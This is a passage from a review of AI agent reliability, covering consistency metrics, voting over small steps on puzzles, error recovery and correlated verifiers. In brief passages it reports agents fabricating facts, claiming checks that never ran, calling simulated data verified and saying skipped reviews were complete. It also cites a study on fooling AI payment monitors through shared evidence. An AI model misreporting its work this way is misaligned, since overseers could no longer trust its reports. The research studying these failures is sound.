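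They measure a task's outcome consistency as (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of the five runs that succeeded. It equals 1 if all five succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains that the formula in an early version of the paper scored any task without a unanimous result as zero, so the older consistency figures are too low. The team also closed several loopholes that had let agents find the GAIA answers, for example on public websites.

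The figures below come from the tracker's τ-bench pages for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 and from its GAIA results. The last column shows the consistency we would expect if every task had the average chance of success.

| Model and test | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Expected if all tasks were alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, τ-bench | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.5, τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.48 |
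| GPT-5.5, GAIA | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, GAIA | 52.5% | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GAIA | 76.2% | 0.83 | 0.42 |

In every row, the runs agree far more often than they would if all tasks were alike, so most of the variation is again between tasks. A high consistency score doesn't mean that an agent is accurate. On GAIA, the least accurate of the 15 agents answered only 12.9% of the questions correctly but scored 0.84 for outcome consistency, because it failed so regularly. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the same consistency score and answered 79.2% correctly.

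Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of large gains in accuracy have brought only small gains in reliability. The GPT figures on τ-bench fit this conclusion, since accuracy rose by 19 points and consistency hardly moved. The Gemini figures on GAIA fit it less well, since outcome consistency rose from 0.73 to 0.83. The combined consistency score rose only from 0.72 to 0.76 because it also measures whether the agent took the same actions in the same order and at the same cost, which may matter to an auditor but not to a user who only wants the right answer.

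The researchers also had the agents rate their own confidence after each task. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 rated a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These ratings help a user decide which results to check, but a user who relied on them would still miss many wrong answers.

Agents seemed to cope well with obvious errors. When researchers disrupted 20% of tool calls with faults such as time-outs, most models stayed close to their usual accuracy. However, according to the published procedure, the testing software itself retries a disrupted call up to three times, so agents would have to handle an error in only about 2% of calls.

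The tracker's newest model dates from May 2026, and its two benchmarks cover a narrow range of tasks. The team also set randomness to zero where a model allowed it, so agents in ordinary use may vary more than these did.

### Gradual drift or sudden derailment

*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) investigates why an agent succeeds at a task on one run and fails on the next. It uses results from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models each attempted 108 office and technical tasks three times. All three runs failed in 65% of model-task pairs and succeeded in 12.5%. The remaining 22.5% had mixed results. If all pairs had been equally likely to succeed, about 54% would have been mixed.

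Lee compared the good and bad runs within the mixed pairings, where the model and the task are the same. For each task, he defined the usual solution path as the set of tools used in more than half of successful runs by other model families. He then scored from 0 to 1 how closely each run's tools matched this set. If the set contains five tools and a run uses four of them plus one other, the score is 4/6, or 0.67.

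Successful runs scored slightly higher than failed runs, by 0.06 on average, and were closer to the usual path in only 60% of the mixed pairings. Lee found no reliable difference between successful and failed runs in the first half of a run. The difference became clear only towards the end. A call to an unusual tool raised the chance of another unusual call immediately afterwards by 22.7 percentage points, from a baseline of about 18%.

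Lee concludes that agents fail by drifting from the path, with each departure making the next more likely. But an agent may instead run into trouble first, then try unusual tools because the usual ones have stopped working. A single detour can also take several calls, which would make unusual calls cluster even if they did no harm. They clustered almost as strongly in successful runs. Lee argues that random variation between runs makes his comparison causal, but admits that some unmeasured difference could affect both the choice of tools and the result.

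He estimates that restarting the third of runs furthest from the usual path, three quarters of the way through, would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. Nobody has tested this, and the estimate covers only mixed pairings, which one can identify only after several results. In ordinary use, many of the restarted runs would be on tasks that the model always fails.

The gradual drift Lee reports may be compatible with the sudden losses in DELEGATE-52, because the two studies observe different things. Laban and colleagues compare the document before and after each round trip. Lee sees only the names of the tools the agent uses, so a run that reads the wrong file or enters the wrong amount looks the same as a correct run. In the terminal runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, visible trouble typically came well after the decisive error. A sudden early error could therefore look like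 slow drift when only the tool names are visible.

Neither study's results fit a constant error rate per step. In DELEGATE-52, the large losses fall mainly on certain documents, and in Toolathlon, the unusual calls come in clusters. An average error rate can still help compare two models on the same work, but it is a poor predictor of when a particular run will fail. A developer has to check the work itself to find that out, early enough for the agent to change its approach.

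## Splitting work into small steps and voting on each

The simplest way to check a step is to do it several times and compare the answers. If an agent gets a step right 99% of the time and its mistakes are random, the right answer will come up far more often than any wrong one. Repetition takes more calls to the model, but it lowers the error rate so quickly that even a chain of a million steps can become reliable.

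### How the vote works

Suppose a step has one right answer and one wrong one, and each sample of the model's answer is right with probability p. A program keeps sampling until one answer leads the other by k votes.

Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k votes ahead. If it contains w wrong votes, it contains w + k right ones, so its probability is p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w. Swapping every vote gives a mirror-image sequence that ends with the wrong answer k votes ahead and has probability p^w × (1 − p)^(w+k). The original is more likely than its mirror image by a factor of (p/(1 − p))^k, whatever w is. Every sequence has such a partner, so the odds that the right answer wins are p^k to (1 − p)^k, and

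P(right answer wins) = p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

With a lead of one, the formula gives p. At 99% accuracy, each vote added to the lead multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 99. The table applies the formula to a task with 1,048,575 steps, all of which must be right.

| Lead required | Chance of a wrong result per step | Wrong steps expected | Success on the whole task | Average samples per step |
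|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | effectively 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | 107 | effectively 0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 1.08 | 34% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% | 4.1 |

The chance of completing the whole chain is still the product of the steps' success rates, but voting raises each of those rates. At this accuracy, requiring the winning answer to lead by one more vote makes up for a task 99 times as long. To succeed 90% of the time, an agent needs a lead of two votes for a thousand steps, four for a million and five for a billion.

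This calculation assumes that samples err independently, that every step is equally easy, and that p is above one half. If the model gets a step right only 40% of the time, the wrong answer wins the vote 77% of the time with a lead of three and 98% with a lead of ten, so more voting makes the result worse. One such step among the million would cut the success rate in the table's last row from 99% to about 16%.

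Real steps often have more than two possible answers. This usually helps, because the wrong votes are split among several answers, and the right answer only has to be more likely than any single wrong one.

### The dispute over the Towers of Hanoi

The Towers of Hanoi puzzle became the test case for this method after a dispute in 2025 about whether language models can reason. The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

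The dispute began with *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), in which Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple asked reasoning models to write out complete solutions to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The models did well on small towers, but their accuracy dropped to almost zero at around eight disks, or 255 moves. Supplying the algorithm didn't help. As the puzzles neared the size at which accuracy collapsed, the models also began to spend fewer tokens on reasoning, although they had plenty left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that such models may face fundamental barriers to generalisable reasoning.

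Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the test in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus. Some models had stopped partway through and written that the full list would be too long. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one, though he ran too few trials for firm statistics. He also pointed out that some cases of River Crossing, another of Apple's puzzles, have no solution. But he acknowledged that the collapse came well before the models reached their length limits, which allowed for 12 or 13 disks.

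In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the length explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. On Tower of Hanoi, the model still began to fail at around eight disks. On River Crossing, it reliably solved a case with 100 pairs of passengers when the researchers used only solvable puzzles.

A constant error rate per move can produce a steep fall of this kind, even without a failure of reasoning or a limit on length. An agent that gets 99.7% of moves right would complete 83% of six-disk puzzles, 46% of eight-disk puzzles and 5% of ten-disk puzzles.

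The models' actual errors were less regular than that. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could get through more than 100 moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12, which a constant error rate would not predict. Raju and Netrapalli, who included the puzzle among their eight tasks, also report that a formula assuming independent errors fits their data poorly. Their own formula, based on accumulating noise, predicts near-perfect accuracy on short tasks and a decline on longer ones. They offer it as an alternative to the idea that reasoning collapses.

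Apple's finding that giving the model the algorithm didn't help is also easier to explain if the problem was execution. The algorithm should help a model that fails because it can't find the method, but it would do little for one that loses its place after a hundred moves.

### A million moves without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, extended the puzzle to 20 disks, which needs 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, makes a separate call to a model for each move and chooses among the answers by voting.

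Each prompt contains the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. Under the strategy, the model should move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move didn't involve that disk. Otherwise, it should make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. The model replies with its move and the resulting position, and the position in the winning reply goes into the next prompt. Because the prompt leaves out earlier history, it is about as long at the millionth move as at the first.

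Meyerson and colleagues first measured several models' error rates per step on a sample of steps. The rates stayed about the same as the number of disks grew, unlike in the runs where one model wrote the whole solution. They then estimated what each model would cost over the full task and chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before it answers. When its answers were short, it made roughly one error in a thousand steps. At that rate, the voting formula gives a 35% chance of completing the task with a lead of two votes and 99.9% with a lead of three, so they used three.

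MAKER also discards suspect answers before they count as votes. It rejects any answer that exceeds 750 tokens or has the wrong format, including any position that doesn't contain each of the 20 disks exactly once. Long answers tended to come from reasoning that had gone wrong. In one example, the model treated a disk underneath another as movable, so it listed three legal moves where the strategy should leave only one. It then repeated itself until it reached a limit of 2,048 tokens.

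Accuracy fell to about 90% once answers passed roughly 700 tokens. Such answers were so rare that discarding them hardly changed the average error rate, but it helped more by reducing the number of steps where the first two votes were both wrong. If errors were independent, the whole task should contain only one or two such steps. There were many more when MAKER accepted long answers and tried to repair faulty formatting, so several samples evidently shared some of the same confusions.

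The full run finished without an error. Most steps needed three votes, but step 10,241 needed 18. The wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues published for this step came from reading a peg's list of disks from the wrong end, which made the bottom disk, disk 14, appear to be on top. Two of these answers contained the same illegal move, but the new position was written differently in each, so MAKER counted them as different candidates. The vote would have been closer if they had matched.

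The lead that the winning answer needs grows with the logarithm of the task's length, so the total number of calls for n steps grows in proportion to n ln n. This holds only if each call covers a small step. An agent with 99% accuracy per step gets a stretch of 1,000 steps entirely right about once in 23,000 attempts, so voting on whole stretches would typically take tens of thousands of samples before two right answers matched. In Meyerson and colleagues' analysis, the cost of the model calls rises exponentially with the number of steps per call.

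The experiment is relevant to the earlier dispute because a small model could carry out every kind of step in the puzzle, so the models that failed at eight disks can't have failed because individual moves were too hard. The researchers supplied the strategy to separate execution from insight, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could have found it. It was also a single successful run on a puzzle that a short program can solve, so it shows that voting can work at this scale, but not how often it will work on other tasks.

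### Steps that the model keeps getting wrong

Pushkin and Abbé found in *LEAD* (2026) that voting was much less dependable on Checkers Jumping, another of Apple's puzzles. In this puzzle, n red pieces and n blue pieces face each other along a row with one empty cell between them. The two colours must swap places by sliding into the empty cell or jumping over a piece of the other colour. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 195 for 13 pieces of each colour, far fewer than the million moves of the 20-disk tower.

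Pushkin and Abbé again supplied the strategy and used a separate model call for each move. On towers of up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini made errors in no more than 8% of samples on any step. On Checkers Jumping, it got most steps right nearly every time, but with 12 or more pieces a side it got a few steps wrong more than half the time. GPT-5.2 also got some steps wrong that often at 15 pieces a side. Both models had high average accuracy, but voting tends to choose the wrong answer on these steps.

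The models usually chose the right piece to move but made mistakes when writing out the new position, which contains long rows of identical letters. On its most difficult steps, o4-mini left a red piece out of a long red block, while GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue one. The disks in the Towers of Hanoi are easier to copy because they have different numbers. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the pieces too, but did not test this.

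The remedy, also called LEAD, starts with an ordinary set of samples for the next step, one for each piece on a side. If all the samples agree, the program accepts the answer. If they don't, it has the model predict the next eight steps, starting sometimes from the current position and sometimes from the one before. It discards any forecast that contradicts a move already made. Each remaining forecast counts as a vote for its answer to the disputed step, and voting continues until one answer leads by three.

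Starting earlier helps because the same step can be hard in one setting and easy in another. With 15 pieces a side, GPT-5.2 got its hardest step right 50% of the time when the forecast began there, 74% when it began one step earlier and 100% when it began two steps earlier. A forecast that started correctly tended to stay correct, just as earlier errors lead to later ones.

The table gives the share of puzzles each method solved. Both methods made a separate decision for every move.

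| Model | Pieces per side | Moves | Voting on single steps | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0% | 80% |

With voting alone, GPT-5.2 solved almost every 288-move puzzle but none of the 255-move puzzles. Puzzle length can't explain this, but a single step that the model consistently gets wrong can. LEAD didn't always do better than ordinary voting. On puzzles with 14 pieces a side, a Qwen3 model solved 84% with LEAD and 100% with ordinary voting.

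LEAD also uses far more tokens than ordinary voting: about 7 million per puzzle for o4-mini at 13 pieces a side, compared with 1.5 million. And it can miss an error if all the first samples agree on it. At 17 pieces a side, GPT-5.2's first samples were so often unanimous and wrong that Pushkin and Abbé raised their number to 70. If a model is wrong 90% of the time, 17 samples will all be wrong in 17% of cases, but 70 will all be wrong in fewer than one case in a thousand. If the model always makes the same error, no number of samples will produce the disagreement that LEAD relies on.

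The comparison with MAKER isn't entirely fair, because Pushkin and Abbé's version of voting didn't discard suspect answers. They doubt that discarding them would catch systematic errors. But a missing or extra piece makes the row the wrong length, and a check like MAKER's, which counted the disks, would have rejected those answers before the vote.

### What a task has to provide

Both experiments depended on the researchers already knowing what counted as a step and how to choose the next one. In ordinary work, dividing up the task is often the difficult part. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, cite a study in which an expert-designed division of the work raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5 on a task with a lot of context. Systems that automatically divided the work failed at the same task.

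Meyerson and colleagues have begun to automate the splitting. In a preliminary test on multiplication, agents proposed ways to split each problem and other agents voted on the proposals. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit problem and 95% of six-digit ones. Multiplication is a favourable case, though, because every part has a single right answer.

Each call also needs to pass the next one a short, correct description of where the task stands. Twenty numbers fully describe the position of 20 disks, so nothing is lost between calls, but a summary of a half-finished software project may leave out a decision that matters later. Liu and colleagues make a similar point about reasoning, where a correct intermediate answer can omit assumptions that later steps rely on. Voting can't restore the missing information, since all the samples are based on the same summary. The product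 rule also applies to handoffs. If one in 100,000 loses something essential, a task with a million handoffs will lose something essential about ten times.

Switching to a new agent can still help, despite the accuracy lost in the handover. Anchan and Sen tested this on reconciling a ledger, where some entries depended on much earlier ones. They measured how one model's accuracy fell as its context filled up and how much it lost when a new agent took over from a summary. From these figures they predicted that changing agents every five steps would raise the success rate on tasks longer than about ten steps. It did so at 20, 50 and 100 steps, and the success rates were within nine percentage points of the prediction. They didn't test tasks shorter than 20 steps, so the ten-step threshold remains untested.

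Finally, a program has to tell whether two answers are the same. MAKER counted two answers as the same only if both the move and the position matched exactly. But two good replies to a customer will rarely match word for word, and two programmers may fix the same fault in different ways. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a language model could judge whether two answers are equivalent, but its mistakes would affect the vote.

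Open-ended work seldom meets all these conditions. Suppose an agent has to find out why a company's website is losing orders. It can't list the steps in advance, because each finding determines where to look next. The relevant facts are spread over code, logs and conversations, and nobody knows yet which of them belong in a summary. If five samples propose five different sensible places to look, each gets one vote and there is no majority.

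Parts of such work may still suit voting. In the business trip, an agent could read the meeting's date from the invitation several times and compare the results, and do the same for the traveller's details. But these steps were already 99% accurate. The weakest step, choosing a flight, requires balancing price, time and baggage, and reasonable answers differ.

### When the samples share a mistake

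Samples from one model are never fully independent, since they come from the same training and usually the same prompt. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for the cost of this. If N voters are each right with probability p, and ρ is the average correlation between them, the variance of the share of right votes is

p(1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N.

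N voters with a correlation of ρ between each pair therefore give as steady an average as N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent voters. If ρ is 0.2, ten voters are equivalent to 3.6 independent ones and a hundred to 4.8, and adding more never raises the equivalent above five.

Taking more samples may produce the right answer without making it the most common one. *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) reports results for an older model, Llama 3 70B, on competition mathematics. Raising the number of samples from 16 to 1,024 increased the share of problems with at least one right answer from 80% to 95%, but the most common answer was still right only about 60% of the time. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that on hard science questions, voting lowered the chance of a right answer on most of the problems for the small models tested. When a wrong answer is already the most likely one, additional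 samples make it more likely to win the vote.

Better reasoning doesn't remove the problem. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, reasoning made two wrong answers to the same question more likely to match. On one set of mathematics problems, the chance of a match rose from 30% to 49% for the larger model. Reasoning also made errors rarer, so voting helped about as much overall with reasoning on as with it off. Giving more weight to confident answers didn't reliably beat a plain majority vote in any of the 280 combinations of method, model and test.

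Pushkin and Abbé found that different models mostly struggled with different steps, which suggests that using different models to vote could help. Errors about facts and their interpretation seem to overlap more. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. Part of that shortfall may come from weak models outvoting strong ones, which can happen even when their errors don't coincide.

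Voting therefore works better against hallucinations that vary from sample to sample, like the three different birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai, than against misreadings, which are more likely to repeat. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), three runs of a Gemini model often misjudged a scene in the same way, for example by counting one person twice across two shots. Their majority vote scored 77.4, while a single ordinary run scored 78.5.

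The most dangerous case for an agent is a false statement already in its context. In the earlier booking example, a summary recorded the 9:40 flight as refundable when it wasn't. Every sample of the next step would be based on that summary, which makes paying for the flight look sensible. The vote could be unanimous. Taking a hundred more samples would be no more likely to reveal the mistake, but looking up the fare conditions once would reveal it.

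## Checking and repairing errors during a run

Looking up the fare conditions would show that the 9:40 flight isn't refundable. But if the agent has already paid, the traveller still has the wrong ticket, and the false note stays in the agent's memory. Dealing with an error therefore requires noticing that something is wrong, finding the step where it began, and removing its effects.

An agent can notice an error without finding its origin or repairing the damage. In one run that Wang and colleagues studied, a team of agents had listed gyms and their distances. The agent checking the list noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. It would have had to go back to the step that produced the distances, replace them, and check the list again.

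### Agents that know about an error

Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SecondChance*, tested which of these abilities agents lack. They collected 129 errors that agents made in customer service and other tasks, and saved the state of each task just after the error. Twelve models then took over from that point. Some got no help, while others were told that an earlier action was wrong, which action it was, or how to repair it.

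The table gives the results for all models combined and for the best one, GPT-6.1-sol. A complete recovery means the model corrected the error, finished the task without doing other damage and, if there was a customer, told the customer about the error.

| Help | All models: corrected | All models: complete recovery | GPT-6.1-sol: corrected | GPT-6.1-sol: complete recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
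| None | 2% | 2% | 21% | 16% |
| Notice of an error | 2% | 2% | 21% | 15% |
| Its location | 2% | 2% | 27% | 16% |
| A repair plan | 11% | 5% | 43% | 27% |

Most models did no better once they knew where the error was, so noticing and locating errors can't be the only obstacles. The rates were low partly because 15 of the errors were impossible to fix and the researchers knew of no fix for another 57. When it had a plan, GPT-6.1-sol recovered completely from 13 of the 18 customer-service errors with a known fix. It was also the only model to correct any customer-service error without a plan, so this ability may be improving quickly.

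A run can also pass its final test without repairing an earlier error. In a set of tasks using personal apps, 84 runs passed the final test, but 40 of them left the original error in place. In some of those 40, the user had still paid twice.

*CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li et al., 2026) had six agents resume their own failed desktop runs up to 25 steps after the error, without warning them about it. No agent recognised more than 44% of its errors at any of the points tested. On average, agents completed the task in 15.6% of the runs where they recognised the error and 12.2% of those where they didn't.

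Training can help with both noticing and repair. Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 8,577 runs that began with an agent's real error and ended with a verified repair. These runs are close to the collection of mistakes and corrections that Razied, defending LeCun, doubted anyone would produce. The model's recognition rate rose from 19.9% to 35.2%, while the same amount of training on successful runs raised it to 23.6%. The trained model also did better on tasks it started from scratch. But even with three attempts, it completed fewer than 5% of the tasks that its untrained version had spoiled.

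### Evidence that agents didn't use

Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems, mostly on research questions, with a few on programming tasks. For each run, an instance of Anthropic's Claude read the whole record and filled in a form with 38 fields, including where the error began, what contradicted it and how the agents responded.

The errors began early. In the 88 runs where the researchers could measure the starting point, the median was 18% of the way through. Of the 95 errors, 42% were wrong choices made with adequate information, 26% were fabrications and 11% were observations that an agent misread or ignored. The fabrications included invented facts, claims of checks that never took place and placeholders passed to a tool as if they were real values.

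In 68 runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. In 88% of those 68 runs, the agents either never mentioned this evidence (41 runs) or acknowledged it but carried on (19 runs). They acted on it in only seven.

An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs. The agents responded in 34, usually by making a new plan or trying again. Four of these responses removed part of the error, and none removed all of it. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the same problem returned in another form.

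These figures don't show how often agents use evidence or repair errors in general, because every run in the sample had failed. Runs in which an agent noticed a contradiction in time and fixed the error were more likely to succeed and so be excluded. The annotator also recorded only errors that contributed to the failure, so fully repaired errors would almost never be counted. Wang and colleagues mention other errors in the same runs that agents repaired, and most of the successful terminal runs in Zhao and colleagues' study included a recovery.

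According to the annotations, restoring the agent's state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In another 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated it. In ten of those runs, the managing agent had given its team a garbled or different version of the task, and the team would still have had the wrong task after its state was restored.

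The study has other important limits. Wang and colleagues report no data on whether people would agree with Claude's labels, although in 59% of the 88 runs, the origin Claude chose was within one step of the decisive step that people had already marked. The runs were not a random sample, and almost none changed anything in an outside system. The researchers also did not rerun the agents to test any remedy, so the figure of 35 is a judgement about what would have happened.

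A text search, which doesn't depend on Claude's judgement, showed that the model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent in 26 of 58 runs by the agent system Magentic-One. In 25 of those 26, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. A reviewer who read only the agents' reasoning would have looked for the cause there instead of in the filter and the harness.

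### Finding the first mistake

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, used a larger sample of 2,518 runs, including successful ones, in software engineering, terminal work and biological data analysis. People looked for the first mistake in each run and found one in 1,122 of the runs.

The agent failed to complete the task in 69.5% of those 1,122 runs. In 38.5%, its reasoning never acknowledged the mistake, according to language models that read the record. When agents did notice, an error message had usually prompted them. Without any visible sign of trouble, they caught the mistake only about one time in seven.

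Agents did not recover more often where they noticed their mistakes more often. In software engineering, they overlooked their mistake in 76% of cases but still solved 72% of the tasks. In terminal work, they usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19%. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, since software tests expose errors and confirm repairs. They describe this comparison as tentative. The terminal tasks may also have been harder.

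The researchers then tested whether language models could find the first mistake by reading the record of a failed run. The best accuracy was 26.8% in software engineering and 32.3% in terminal work. In both, GPT-5.5's answer was within three steps of the mistake about half the time. A developer could therefore often avoid the mistake by restarting the run a few steps before the point the model identified. However, 43% of the failed runs had no single decisive mistake.

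To improve on these results, Rahman and colleagues trained a small model called Scout to label each step right or wrong. They first trained it on labelled runs with written explanations, then rewarded it when its labels matched the human ones. They calculated the reward by multiplying its accuracy on right steps by its accuracy on wrong ones, so calling every step right scored zero on failed runs. Averaging the two figures would have given that strategy 50%. Scout located first mistakes better than much larger models did.

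When Scout chose among several finished attempts at the same task, the success rate rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on 89 terminal tasks. It rose from 75.6% to 78.0% on software tasks and from 50.1% to 53.2% on biology tasks, a subject Scout was not trained on. Scout achieved these gains by picking a better attempt, as voting does, not by repairing one. The researchers suggest using Scout to stop an agent at its first mistake, but they did not measure how well that works. Selection also helps little when each attempt sends real emails or makes real payments.

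### How much a verifier helps

Suppose an agent gets 95% of steps right, and a verifier catches 80% of its errors but wrongly rejects 5% of its good steps. The agent repeats any step that the verifier rejects. Out of 10,000 attempts, 9,500 are right, and the verifier accepts 9,025 of them. The other 500 are wrong, and it accepts 100. The accepted steps are therefore

9,025 / (9,025 + 100) = 98.9%

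correct. The agent needs 10,000/9,125, or about 1.1, attempts for each accepted step.

In general, if p is the agent's accuracy, m the share of errors that the verifier misses and f the share of good steps that it rejects, then

accuracy of accepted steps = p(1 − f) / (p(1 − f) + (1 − p)m).

The verifier improves accuracy only if it rejects wrong steps more often than right ones. The table shows the effect over a 50-step plan in which every accepted step must be right.

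| Checks on each step | Accuracy of accepted steps | Success over 50 steps | Attempts per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 8% | 1.00 |
| One verifier | 98.9% | 58% | 1.10 |
| Two verifiers that miss errors independently | 99.8% | 89% | 1.16 |
| Two verifiers that miss the same errors | 98.8% | 56% | 1.15 |
| One verifier that misses all the agent's errors | 94.8% | 7% | 1.05 |

The gain disappears in the last row because the verifier has the same blind spot as the agent. If both rely on the summary's description of the fare as refundable, the verifier will approve the payment for the same reason the agent proposed it. The only steps it rejects are good ones, so errors make up a slightly larger share of the steps it accepts. Adding a second verifier with the same blind spot is also slightly harmful.

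The calculation assumes that each new attempt has the same 95% chance of being right. But if the agent gets a particular step wrong every time, the verifier will eventually let an error through. If the verifier has a 20% chance of missing the error each time, this takes five attempts on average. A harness should therefore treat repeated rejections as a reason to change the approach or ask for help.

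Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, analyses what happens when a system adds more checks of the same kind. Errors that pass one check tend to be hard for the next check to catch. In one example, half the answers are right before checking, and each check misses 30% of errors on average. If the misses were independent, 99.8% of the answers that passed five checks would be right. With a moderate correlation between the checks, 95.3% would be right.

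If some errors are invisible to every check of that kind, there is also an upper limit on accuracy. Suppose the checks never reject a good step, and b is the share of errors that they can never catch. However many checks there are, accuracy cannot exceed

p / (p + (1 − p)b).

If accuracy is 95% and checks miss one error in five because of a blind spot, the limit is 98.96%. This matches the earlier figure for silent errors, because an error that no check can detect is a silent error.

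Current models are often much worse verifiers than the one in this example. In Rahman and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the failed software runs but, judging from the published figures, also rejected about 55% of the successful ones. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected about 17% of the successful runs but caught only 32% of the failed ones. The models judged whole runs, so they may do better on single steps.

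### Reviewers that share errors

Using several reviewers helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges. By the same formula as for voters, the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate judges, even when they came from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more overlap in errors among accurate models, and among models from the same developer.

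Giving a reviewer different evidence may help more than choosing a different model. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), every judge scored at least 0.775 with the source document and none scored above 0.587 without it, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

Wang and colleagues cite a similar result from a study of AI monitors that approve payments. Every reliable way of fooling the monitors used a source of evidence that the monitors shared. A rule that counted independent sources instead of votes blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best equally safe voting rule blocked 7.4%.

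### Can a model correct itself?

A model reviewing its own work usually has the same evidence and habits as when it made the error. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes made their answers worse. They may struggle partly because the text is their own. Han cites research on 14 open models, which on average missed 64.5% of their own errors but caught the same errors when the text came from elsewhere.

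Reasoning models are a partial exception. Reinforcement learning rewards them for reaching the right answer, so correcting a mistake along the way can increase their reward. This may be one reason DeepSeek-R1 lasted so much longer than DeepSeek-V3 on the running-sum task. Some experimental models that reason without writing out words also revise their answers. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026), one such model switched answers on 32% of multiple-choice questions, and 52% of the switches led to the right answer.

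A model can correct arithmetic or logic in this way because it already has all the information it needs. Reasoning can't supply a missing fact, such as the fare conditions. Rahman and colleagues' sample included GPT-5, a reasoning model, yet agents in the sample still rarely noticed mistakes that had no visible sign. The 2023 finding therefore no longer holds for many reasoning problems, but it is still a useful warning about errors that only new information can reveal.

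Agents may also skip the review. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which, in 68% of runs, coding agents left out files they were supposed to review. In 80% of those runs, they claimed the review was complete or didn't disclose the omission.

### Comparing ways to check and repair

The table compares seven methods. The last column gives the share of Wang and colleagues' 95 failed runs in which Claude judged that the method could have both detected the error and reached the affected part of the system.

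| Method | What it sees | What it misses | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executable tests | Whether a program, file or database meets set conditions | Requirements that nobody wrote a test for | 21% |
| Rereading the environment | The current page, file or account | Anything the environment doesn't show | 43% |
| Source records for stored facts | Where a fact came from | Errors in the source, or in how the agent read it | 38% |
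| Independent reviewer | Evidence in the record that the agent didn't use | Errors it shares, and evidence it never receives | 74% |
| Self-review | The agent's own reasoning and context | Assumptions it doesn't question | Not assessed |
| Rollback | Nothing by itself | Effects outside the saved state | 1% |
| Human approval | The proposed action and the evidence shown with it | Whatever the request leaves out | 33% |

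The figure for rollback can be low even though restoring an earlier state would have been enough in 35 runs. Saving states doesn't detect errors, so something else has to determine when to restore one.

Executable tests have the strongest practical support because they don't depend on a model's opinion. They probably explain much of the recovery in Rahman and colleagues' software tasks. But they cover only what their author thought to check. For example, a test that checks whether a website's pages load won't show whether it is the website the customer wanted.

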